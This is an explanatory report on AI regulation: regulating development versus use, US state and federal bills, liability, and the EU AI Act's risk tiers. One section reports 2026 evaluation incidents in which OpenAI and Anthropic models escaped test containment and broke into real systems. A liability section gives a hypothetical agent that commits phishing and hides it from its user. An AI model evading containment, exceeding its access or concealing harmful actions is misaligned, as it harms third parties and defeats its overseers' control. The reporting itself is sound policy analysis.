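# Regulating AI by development or by use, and proposals to pause development

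## Development, release and use: what a law on AI can regulate

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that govern how companies build and release AI, and how people and organisations use it. Most of it is recent. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, reports that American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024, and enacted almost 150. These laws can address quite different problems. The press has called both Colorado's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 landmarks, but Colorado's act was about bias in automated decisions, while California's is about catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

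Lawmakers disagree about which stage of AI to regulate. Some would leave research and training alone and regulate harmful uses. Others put duties on the companies that train the most capable models, and some proposals would stop part of that training. Knowing how an AI product is made and who controls each stage helps explain what is at stake.

### From the chip to the job applicant

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the path from computer chips to harm from AI into seven stages. A law meant to prevent harm from a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, could apply at any of them.

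AI development begins with chips, and a law can regulate their sale. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised processors, which very few companies can supply. Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for designing AI chips, TSMC fabricates about 90 percent of advanced chips, and ASML makes all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use. The United States has regulated chip sales through export controls since late 2022. Having so few sellers makes enforcement easier, but the same chips can be used for many purposes, so a restriction that slows a foreign weapons programme also slows medical research.

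Most developers rent their computing power from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. At this second stage, a law can require the provider to check who its customers are, report very large jobs, or cut a customer off, which it can do immediately. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from March 2026, targets the data centres themselves.

A law can also regulate collecting, selling and training on data, which for a hiring tool might include old applications as well as text from the web. Illinois requires consent before a company collects biometric data, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has even ordered companies to delete whole models after serious misuse of data.

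At the fourth stage, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind trains the model. A law can govern the training, the tests that the company runs, what it publishes about them, and its decision to release the model. At the fifth stage, a software vendor builds the product by writing a program that feeds each CV to the model and turns the answers into a ranked list. Here a law can limit bias, require the vendor to report failures, or forbid the product, as Illinois did with AI therapy chatbots in 2025.

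The sixth stage consists of the platforms through which an AI's output reaches people, such as online marketplaces, gig-work services and social networks. This stage matters a great deal for deepfakes, though little for the hiring tool. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law, requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent.

The user, in this case the employer, is last in the chain. Here a law can regulate the decision to rely on the ranking, by requiring a qualified person to review it or the company to keep a record of how it reached its choice. The applicant is outside the chain, since she never uses the tool and may not know that it exists. A law can give her a claim against someone in the chain, and much of the dispute over AI regulation is about who that should be.

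One company can operate at several stages of the chain. Google rents out computing power, owns a vast store of data in YouTube, trains models and sells products built on them. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore divide the chain by role rather than by company, so that a law can apply to a function whichever company performs it.

### Models, systems and who answers for them

A model is the trained network, in effect a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turns an input into an output. A system is the product around the model, including the interface, instructions, filters and connections to other software. The hiring tool is a system. If the model inside it could also draft emails or write code elsewhere, it is a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks and go into many products.

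A statute on "AI development" could bind a handful of laboratories or a large share of everyone who writes software, depending on whether it covers models or systems. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a commentary on American AI legislation, estimates that dozens of significant new frontier models are developed each year, and that the leading ones cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Frontier models are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. New AI systems number in the hundreds of thousands and probably the millions, and some of their makers are hobbyists.

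Lawmakers often identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. Anyone with access to the records can count it. But it is only a proxy for what a model can do, and better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

A developer can release a model in different ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, which lets it change or withdraw the model later. It can also publish the weights. Anyone can then download, alter and run the open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it, so a rule that depends on the developer's continuing control has to apply before publication. A developer may also use its own model inside the company without releasing it, for instance to write code or run experiments. This is called internal deployment, and a law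 that applies only from the moment of sale does not cover it.

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the framework would have to cover decisions about both internal and external deployment.

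A developer builds or trains a model or system. EU law uses the term "provider" for one who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*, from the software industry's lobby group BSA, gives the example of a bank, the deployer, that buys a tool from another company to detect fraudulent transactions. The developer can assess the risks that arise in training, while the bank is better placed to see what goes wrong once the tool is used on real customers.

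Papers and laws use "developer" and "deployer" differently. *Mapping AI Policy*, by Curl and Rozenshtein, calls the vendor that builds the hiring tool an "application deployer" and the employer an "end user". State laws such as Colorado's SB 26-189, on automated decisions about people, mostly divide those who build AI software from those who operate it, so in Colorado the same vendor is a developer. In the Great American AI Act, a federal draft, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to others, so most of the vendor's work happens after deployment, even though the vendor is developing a product.

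The meaning of "development" matters legally because the federal draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", while leaving them free to regulate use. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks the bar would apply broadly and that courts would probably not confine it to the few state laws on frontier models. *A Missing Word*, which supports the clause, replies that Bullock misread "AI model development" as "AI development", and that most state laws concern systems rather than models. The reply looks right about the wording, but it doesn't settle whether the bar would cover a law about systems that companies can obey only by changing the model.

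### Which act, whose duty, and when

Any rule on AI has to specify which activity it governs, who owes the duty, and whether the duty applies before or after harm occurs. People often confuse these questions, as if a rule for developers had to cover training and apply in advance.

States have responded to much the same worry about chatbots that act as therapists by regulating different activities. Illinois banned companies from offering these chatbots to the public. A Tennessee bill would instead regulate development, by making it a felony to train a language model for emotional support.

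Lawyers distinguish ex ante rules, which someone must satisfy before starting an activity, from ex post rules, which impose consequences after harm occurs. A required safety test is ex ante, while a lawsuit for damages is ex post, although the prospect of being sued may make a company more careful beforehand. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that the case for acting in advance is stronger when harm is fast or irreversible, as with a deepfake in the last days of an election. But legislators must then predict the harm, which is hard for a technology with so many uses, and they may forbid too much.

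Ex ante and ex post rules also burden different people. Ex ante rules impose costs on developers, who usually pass them on to customers. Ex post rules leave victims to bear the harm first and seek compensation later, and some never seek it. For example, a rejected applicant may never seek it if her loss is small and she has no lawyer, even if the same tool has rejected thousands like her.

A Texas statute known as TRAIGA gives development, use and deployment different roles in a single law. Among other things, it forbids anyone to develop an AI system intended for making illegal deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The prohibited act is development, but whether it is unlawful depends on the use the developer intends. *A Missing Word* points out that the state attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. The Great American AI Act has a milder requirement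 that would apply earlier, under which a frontier developer would have to publish a new model's intended uses and restrictions no later than the day it deploys the model.

A rule about use can also affect training. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group that opposes the draft, argues that no one can fix a discriminatory model at the application level, because deployers have neither the training data nor the weights. If so, a ban on biased hiring tools is in effect a rule about training.

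The claim is too strong. A deployer using an open-weight model has the weights and can retrain it. An employer who discovers that a tool marks women down can stop using it, or have a person do the shortlisting. *A Missing Word* makes a similar point about Idaho's chatbot law, which an operator can satisfy with disclosures, output filters, parental controls and a protocol for suicidal users, without changing the model. ARI's argument about evidence is stronger. Proving that a tool treats people differently by race or sex may require records that only the developer holds, and a law that applies only to employers gives the applicant no way to get them.

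### Five kinds of rule

Most AI laws that legislatures have passed or proposed fall into five kinds, listed here from the one that regulates development least to the one that regulates it most.

1. Liability for misuse penalises the person who does harm with AI and leaves the building of models alone; the TAKE IT DOWN Act, for instance, makes it a crime to publish AI-generated intimate images of someone without consent.
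2. Duties on risky uses attach to particular applications, whatever model runs underneath, as when the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk.
3. Duties on developers of frontier models apply to the company and its way of working, before anyone has put the model to a particular use; under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report a safety incident or breaks its own safety framework.
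4. An approval requirement means that training or release may not go ahead until an authority consents, and the nearest thing in force is China's filing procedure for generative AI services that can sway public opinion.
5. A pause halts a defined kind of development until a date or a condition, and a ban has no built-in end; the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill of September 2026, contains one of each.

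China's filing procedure is an imperfect example because it covers public-facing services, not the training of models. Providers file through local offices of the internet regulator, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says the regulator may take down a service if its provider doesn't file. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed national filing by the end of 2025.

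A law that regulates development is not necessarily more severe than one that regulates use. Illinois closed a whole line of business with a rule about use, whereas SB 53 regulates development but lets it continue. A statute can also regulate more than one stage. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, which it takes to include AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. After that, developers would need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti's (2026) Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in the present Congress.

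A government can also end up with a kind of rule that its legislature never chose. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its model Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely, and Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime. The export-control powers were written for other goods, and Anthropic had no formal process for contesting the decision.

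Britain chose early and openly to regulate AI at the point of use. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces its policy of leaving AI to existing regulators, with no new law on the underlying technology. In a July 2022 paper, the government wrote that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". ChatGPT's release a few months later raised doubts about whether that was enough. The government that took office in 2024 promised to add rules for the most powerful models, but had not delivered them when *From Turing to Tomorrow* was written.

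## The argument for regulating use and not development

The most energetic defenders of Britain's 2022 policy are in the American technology industry. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) told US lawmakers that governments have long regulated how people use technology, and should do the same with AI. Perault works for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, so his employer stands to lose money if models become costlier to build. But the firm argues in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* that its funds, which last 10 to 20 years, would also lose their value if an unsafe AI market collapsed after a public backlash.

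At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

1. Harm from AI happens when somebody uses it. A model that sits on a server injures no one.
2. The user, or the company that runs the application, is best placed to prevent the harm, since the model's maker cannot foresee everything that people will do with it.
3. Existing law already punishes the harm. Fraud and discrimination are illegal with or without AI.
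4. Rules on development weigh most heavily on small firms, and so protect large ones from competition.
5. Governments have historically regulated technologies by use. If someone attacks a neighbour with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and leaves the hammer factory alone.

It follows that the law should restrict or punish harmful uses and leave the building of models alone.

Two well-known AI researchers made much the same case in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on large models that the governor later vetoed. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, called for regulating AI in health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure instead. Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*, wanted regulators to target applications rather than technology. Both have business interests. Jeremy Howard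 runs an AI laboratory, and Andrew Ng has a stake in several start-ups, as the essay *How should AI be regulated?* points out. But the same essay also attributes the view to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who leans towards scepticism about AI. Ritchie and colleagues trace the view in Britain to a 2017 report by the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, which thought that particular uses of machine learning might merit restriction but that a single overarching law would be inappropriate.

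Howard (2024) soon restated his proposal in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, which recommended legislating for systems and not models. This line differs from the one between use and development, because the vendor of a hiring tool develops a system.

### Harm during development

Ng supports the claim that harm happens in use by comparing AI models to electric motors. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and nobody can tell from the motor alone whether the blender is safe. He concludes, following Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that safety is a property of applications.

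The argument for regulating use is mostly right for a hiring tool. Whether an applicant gets a fair hearing depends on the job, the cut-off score and whether a person reads the applications near the bottom of the list, and an engineer who inspected the model would see none of that. But unlike a motor, which does nothing until someone connects it, an AI model can cause harm without any customer using it. In the summer of 2026, several models broke into other organisations' computers while their own developers were testing them.

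OpenAI disclosed the best-known case on July 21. It had been running cybersecurity evaluations to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI had built only for internal use, and the models were running with fewer safeguards than a released product has.

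In July OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. By late August the company was calling it a "warning shot", evidence that capable AI agents can work around technical controls and take "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI responded by isolating its tests more strictly, reducing internet access and increasing monitoring, and said it would pace the growth of capabilities when safety required it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that no company will solve AI safety by working in secret, and that every defender should have broad access to AI.

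Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. TechSpot reports that the cases came from six of 141,006 runs. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open. By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, from tests by the same partner. According to its alignment assessment of that date, a wider search of its transcripts found nothing else as serious.

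Anthropic's account of the cause changed over those weeks. Forkast reports that the company at first blamed the incidents more on a "harness and operational failure" than on the models' alignment (a harness is the software that runs a test). In September Anthropic judged the behaviour itself misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute's testers had deliberately given one of the same models internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

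A defender of the argument can reply that running a test is also a use, and that the developer is then the user. This preserves the premise, but if "use" includes what OpenAI does with an unreleased model on its own computers, then regulating only use no longer exempts a developer's internal tests. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the idea of punishing the wrongdoer, because laws against hacking generally punish a person who meant to break in, and by OpenAI's account nobody meant to.

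The incidents are weaker evidence for restricting training. Anthropic found very few of them, and they required both a badly configured test and a reckless model. The tests were also part of the companies' safety work, since OpenAI ran its own partly to decide which safeguards a model would need. The incidents do support a rule on how developers contain their tests and report failures. A law that applies only once a customer has the product cannot impose such a rule.

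### Who can prevent the harm

Howard compares an AI model to a web browser or a word processor, whose creator cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. Ng adds that users get round the safeguards of closed models with carefully written prompts, known as jailbreaks, and that anyone who has the weights of an open model can train its safeguards away.

All of this is true, but it is an argument only against a law that requires a guarantee, and a law can require reasonable care instead. Ng's point about open weights even favours regulating developers. If nobody can restore the safeguards after publication, the decision to publish is the last chance to prevent some kinds of misuse, and only the developer makes that decision.

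a16z concedes more than Howard or Ng. Lawyers often want liability to fall on the "least cost avoider", the party best positioned to prevent the harm. The firm accepts that developers and deployers are better placed than users to change a design, since a user cannot rewrite a model's weights. Its objection is that they would overdo it. To bring the risk of illegal output close to zero, a company might refuse whole categories of request or give only generic answers, and everyone would have a less useful tool. a16z therefore wants courts to presume that the user is liable for output that he or she prompted, unless the fault clearly lies with the developer, as when it designed the product for wrongdoing. The cost it describes is real. But it is a reason to moderate the developer's duty, and it leaves open whether the user could have prevented anything.

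A rule for one company can also change what another company does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study this, with a regulator and two firms as the players. One firm, the generalist, builds a general-purpose model, and the other, the specialist, adapts it for a particular market, such as hiring. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The firms then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the generalist decides how safe to make its model, and the specialist sees the result and decides how much safety to add. If either firm walks away, neither earns anything.

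In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and each firm's cost rises with the square of its contribution. Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. If the generalist brings safety to *g* and the specialist raises it to *s*, the generalist's profit is *s*/2 − *g*² and the specialist's is *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)². Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25, for a final level of 0.50, because beyond that contribution extra safety would cost the firm more than its half of the extra revenue.

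Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 from the specialist alone. The product is already safer than that, but the rule lets the generalist contribute nothing. The specialist must then reach 0.49 by itself. Its profit falls to about 0.005, but it stays in the market because leaving would earn it zero. The generalist's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the product is less safe than without the rule. By the same arithmetic, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 would reduce safety to exactly that minimum.

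The table compares four rules, using the paper's formulas and holding the split equal.

| Rule | Generalist brings safety to | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

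In the paper's worked example, the firms renegotiate the split once they know the rule. With a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist, safety still ends at 0.49, and the generalist takes about 88 percent of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, as long as both firms receive some of the revenue, there is a minimum just below the unregulated level that makes the product less safe if it applies only to the specialist. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot do this. They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety, and again found both harmful and beneficial rules.

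Rules for both firms do better because each firm would gain if both invested more in safety, but neither can rely on the other to do so. The specialist moves last, so it profits by investing less than it promised. Requiring a minimum from each firm prevents this, and in the example safety doubles while both firms' profits rise.

This result counts against lax rules on use. A strict rule raises safety, as the 0.60 case shows, but the specialist then does nearly all the work and makes no profit. Since many specialists are start-ups, regulating use alone could hurt the firms Perault wants to protect.

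Laufer writes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model does not measure any existing law, and that lawmakers cannot use it to choose between liability, audits and taxes. The model also assumes that the specialist can make up for any safety the generalist leaves out, and that a safer product earns more. The first assumption fails if the specialist cannot repair a flaw in the base model. The second may fail when the people at risk are not the customers.

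### What existing law leaves out

Perault is right that the law has no general exception for AI. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and American authorities can also use civil rights, antitrust and consumer protection law. He thinks they lack the capacity to enforce these laws, such as prosecutors with technical training and agencies that share information. a16z also warns that such laws are "paper tigers" without enforcement.

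These laws work best when the wrongdoer acted on purpose, can be found and can pay. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, gives an example with no such person. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that a careful user would not notice. The user has done nothing unreasonable. To win against the developer, the victims would have to name a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft, and they may not be able to.

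The victims of the phishing emails are third parties, people with no contract or other market relationship with the company whose AI harmed them. Dissatisfied customers can switch to a competitor, which gives the company some reason to be careful even without a law, but these victims can't apply that pressure. The company and the user who wanted a profitable business both benefit from a cheap and powerful agent while strangers suffer part of the harm, so both will tend to spend too little on safety.

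A negligence lawsuit corrects this only in part, because courts ask a narrow question. When a heavy car hits a pedestrian, Weil notes, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a company followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

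Very large harms create another problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 million, since bankruptcy limits what it can lose. A $5 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth the money for society, but it would cost the company more than the company could expect to save. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though only up to the limit of the policy.

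Some of a16z's proposals would make liability more predictable for start-ups but leave victims with more of the cost of a disaster. The firm suggests that lawmakers consider a cap on damages and a deadline, counted from a product's release, after which nobody could sue. It also wants each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault, so if one is bankrupt, the victim doesn't receive that share.

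Weil nevertheless prefers liability to prescriptive rules or official approval. He argues that liability works even when experts disagree about how large the risks are, because payment follows actual harm. He disagrees with Perault about who should pay. He helped design a Rhode Island bill that would hold the developer liable when its AI does something that would be a wrong if a human did it, and neither the user nor any intermediary intended or could have foreseen it. One can therefore accept a16z's case for acting after harm occurs but reject its view that the developer should usually not be held liable.

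### Small firms and large ones

Perault writes that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law, while a start-up cannot. Howard also points to the cost of fees, audits and legal advice. Neither gives figures, but the basic point is sound, since a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's budget.

The usual answer is a threshold below which the rules don't apply. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would require companies to build the technical means to shut down or slow their powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would apply only to companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power.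 A start-up that spent $5 million on training would have no duties. Thresholds have design problems, but they answer the simple version of the complaint.

Regulating development can hurt even start-ups that are exempt from the rules, because many small firms build on open-weight models that larger companies publish. Howard and a16z both argue that a developer that may have to pay for what others do with its weights will stop publishing them. How serious this effect is depends on the duty the law imposes. Liability for every downstream misuse could well end open publication by large companies, whereas a duty to report safety incidents gives a developer much less reason to stop.

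Rules on use also burden small firms. A law on hiring tools applies to a vendor with ten employees and one such tool as soon as it has a customer, unless the law exempts firms below a certain size.

### Hammers, protocols and medicines

Perault's historical examples include the hammer and the internet. He writes that Congress helped the internet grow with a 1992 law, without putting any duties on the development of TCP/IP, the protocol computers use to exchange data over a network. The law governed the browsers and websites that people used directly, and held developers and users responsible if they broke it.

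The history is accurate, but the examples are selective. In the United States, a company needs the approval of the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new medicine. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor's construction as well as its operation. All three agencies regulate a product before anyone has misused it. Drug law is a closer precedent for the test incidents of 2026 than the hammer is, because it also covers the developer's own experiments. A company generally needs clearance before it gives an unapproved drug to human volunteers.

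Lawmakers have often regulated the maker in advance when buyers cannot detect a product's danger or a single failure can hurt many people. A patient cannot judge a drug by looking at it, and a failed reactor harms people who never chose to use it. Hammers are treated differently because anyone can see what a hammer does, and a careless owner hurts one or two people.

AI models fall on both sides of this line. A small model that sorts emails is much like Ng's electric motor, but a model that can break into other companies' systems without being told to is not, and its developer can discover this before anyone else. There are therefore historical precedents for regulating either use or development, and the choice between them depends on what a particular model can do. Ritchie and colleagues similarly would have Britain keep its existing regulators for most uses and add a flexible regulator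 for the most advanced AI development.

### How far federal policy has adopted the distinction

The Trump administration has used the distinction mainly to limit state regulation. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* of March 20, 2026, the White House (2026) asked Congress to preempt, or override with federal law, state AI laws it considers burdensome. It argued that states should not be able to regulate AI development because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. It also argued, in line with Perault's hammer example, that states should not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

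States would keep their general laws against fraud and their laws protecting children and consumers. They could also decide where data centres go and how their own agencies use AI.

But the framework would restrict state rules on use too. It says states should not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. An employer may lawfully rank job applicants by hand, so a state law that required special checks only when software does the ranking might be such a burden, depending on what "unduly" means. The framework also opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI and would rely instead on existing agencies and standards written by industry. This limits regulation more than the argument for regulating use does. Perault wants to rely mainly on existing law but allows for new, evidence-based laws on harmful conduct, and Howard explicitly asks for rules on high-risk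 uses.

The framework is a set of recommendations to Congress, which had not enacted the proposed preemption by early December 2026. Earlier attempts had also failed. A 2025 House budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, but the moratorium never became law. Republicans sought support for similar language that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

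The bills that followed in 2026 use the distinction for another purpose. The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June, would combine its three-year bar on state laws with federal duties for the largest developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that these duties include audits twice a year and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complains in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

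After the OpenAI incident, proposals in Congress moved further towards regulating developers. Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days, and Representative Ted Lieu cited the incident as a reason for it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws, but would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. In these House and Senate drafts, the line between development and use helps determine which government regulates developers, whereas Perault asked whether any government should regulate them.

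Until Congress acts, state AI laws remain in force unless a court sets them aside. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, and maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) does not expect the November 2026 midterms to end the patchwork of state laws, but thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

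## How risk-based laws sort uses of AI into tiers

A legislature that wants to regulate AI by use must decide which uses need rules and how strict the rules should be. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, does this by sorting AI systems into tiers according to what they are for. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires some others to make clear that AI is involved, and leaves the rest almost unregulated. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models by capability, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

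The European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in the Official Journal on July 24 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties, added two bans and narrowed part of the high-risk tier. Companies must classify their own products, and their main help is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19. The guidelines are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

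### The steps in order

These tiers apply only to AI systems. Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems that work out from their input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. A payroll program that only applies a fixed formula is normally outside the definition. An AI system doesn't have to use machine learning. The omnibus's list of AI technologies for the bodies that certify products includes expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules that people supply.

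The next step is to check whether Article 5 bans the use. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, for example, except for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live facial recognition in public places only in a few situations. Since December 2, 2026, the article has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent.

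Users break the two new bans only if they set out to make such material. Providers break them by selling a system intended to make it, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design or training makes such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Providers can still develop the technical capability, and the bans apply to them only when they put the system on the market, though some may have to change the training to comply.

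A system that isn't banned may still be high-risk, by one of two routes. The first, in Article 6(1), covers AI systems that are products under the EU laws in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if the product needs a third-party safety assessment, as many medical devices do. The omnibus narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. In a hospital scanner, a feature that saves electricity would normally be excluded, but one that limits the radiation dose would be high-risk. The omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028.

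The second route runs through Article 6(2) and Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

There are only 25 entries, counting critical infrastructure as one, and a system must match one of them as well as belong to the area. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The system is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading, because the firm acts on its own behalf and not for the police.

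The system's intended purpose decides the match. Article 3(12) ties this purpose to what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A promise that a human will make the final decision doesn't affect the match at this step, because human involvement cannot change what the system is for.

A provider can still take a system on the Annex III list out of the tier under Article 6(3), if the system meets one of four conditions:

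1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files before an assessment.

The provider judges for itself whether a condition holds. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. A national authority can later overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules. The exemption does not cover systems classed as high-risk through the product safety route.

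A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people only by age or height does not necessarily count, because it involves no prediction or judgement. A tool that audits a company's past hiring decisions from anonymised data can therefore be exempt, but not if it also evaluates individual recruiters.

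Article 50 sets transparency duties that can apply to a system in any permitted tier. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as artificial. The Commission issued guidelines on these duties on July 20, 2026, less than two weeks before the duties took effect (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

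If none of these steps applies to a system, its provider and deployer have almost no duties under the Act. Article 4 still requires them to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The omnibus weakened this duty, so they no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge.

### A hiring tool, a chatbot and a spam filter

The table runs three systems through the steps.

| Step | Tool that ranks job applicants | General chatbot | Spam filter |
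|---|---|---|---|
| AI system (Article 3) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it infers what is spam |
| Banned practice (Article 5) | No, unless it does something like infer emotions | No, if it has adequate safeguards | No |
| Product safety (Article 6(1)) | No | No | No |
| Use in Annex III (Article 6(2)) | Yes | Depends on how the provider presents it | No |
| Exemption (Article 6(3)) | No | Not if it evaluates people | Not needed |
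| Transparency (Article 50) | Only if it talks to applicants or generates content | Yes | No |
| Result | High-risk | Transparency duties, and possibly high-risk | Almost no duties |

The ranking tool is easy to classify. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *Employment*, a web page of worked examples, classifies a ranking tool as high-risk even when recruiters can override it, because its scores are a main input to their decision.

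The page lists 20 recruitment examples, nine of which are high-risk. Software that schedules interviews is exempt, as is software that checks whether a lawyer belongs to the bar. A program that recommends vacancies to job seekers is outside the list because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees the results. Under the draft guidelines, software that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has supplied the required qualifications, but high-risk if it generates them itself, since the qualifications can determine who gets the job.

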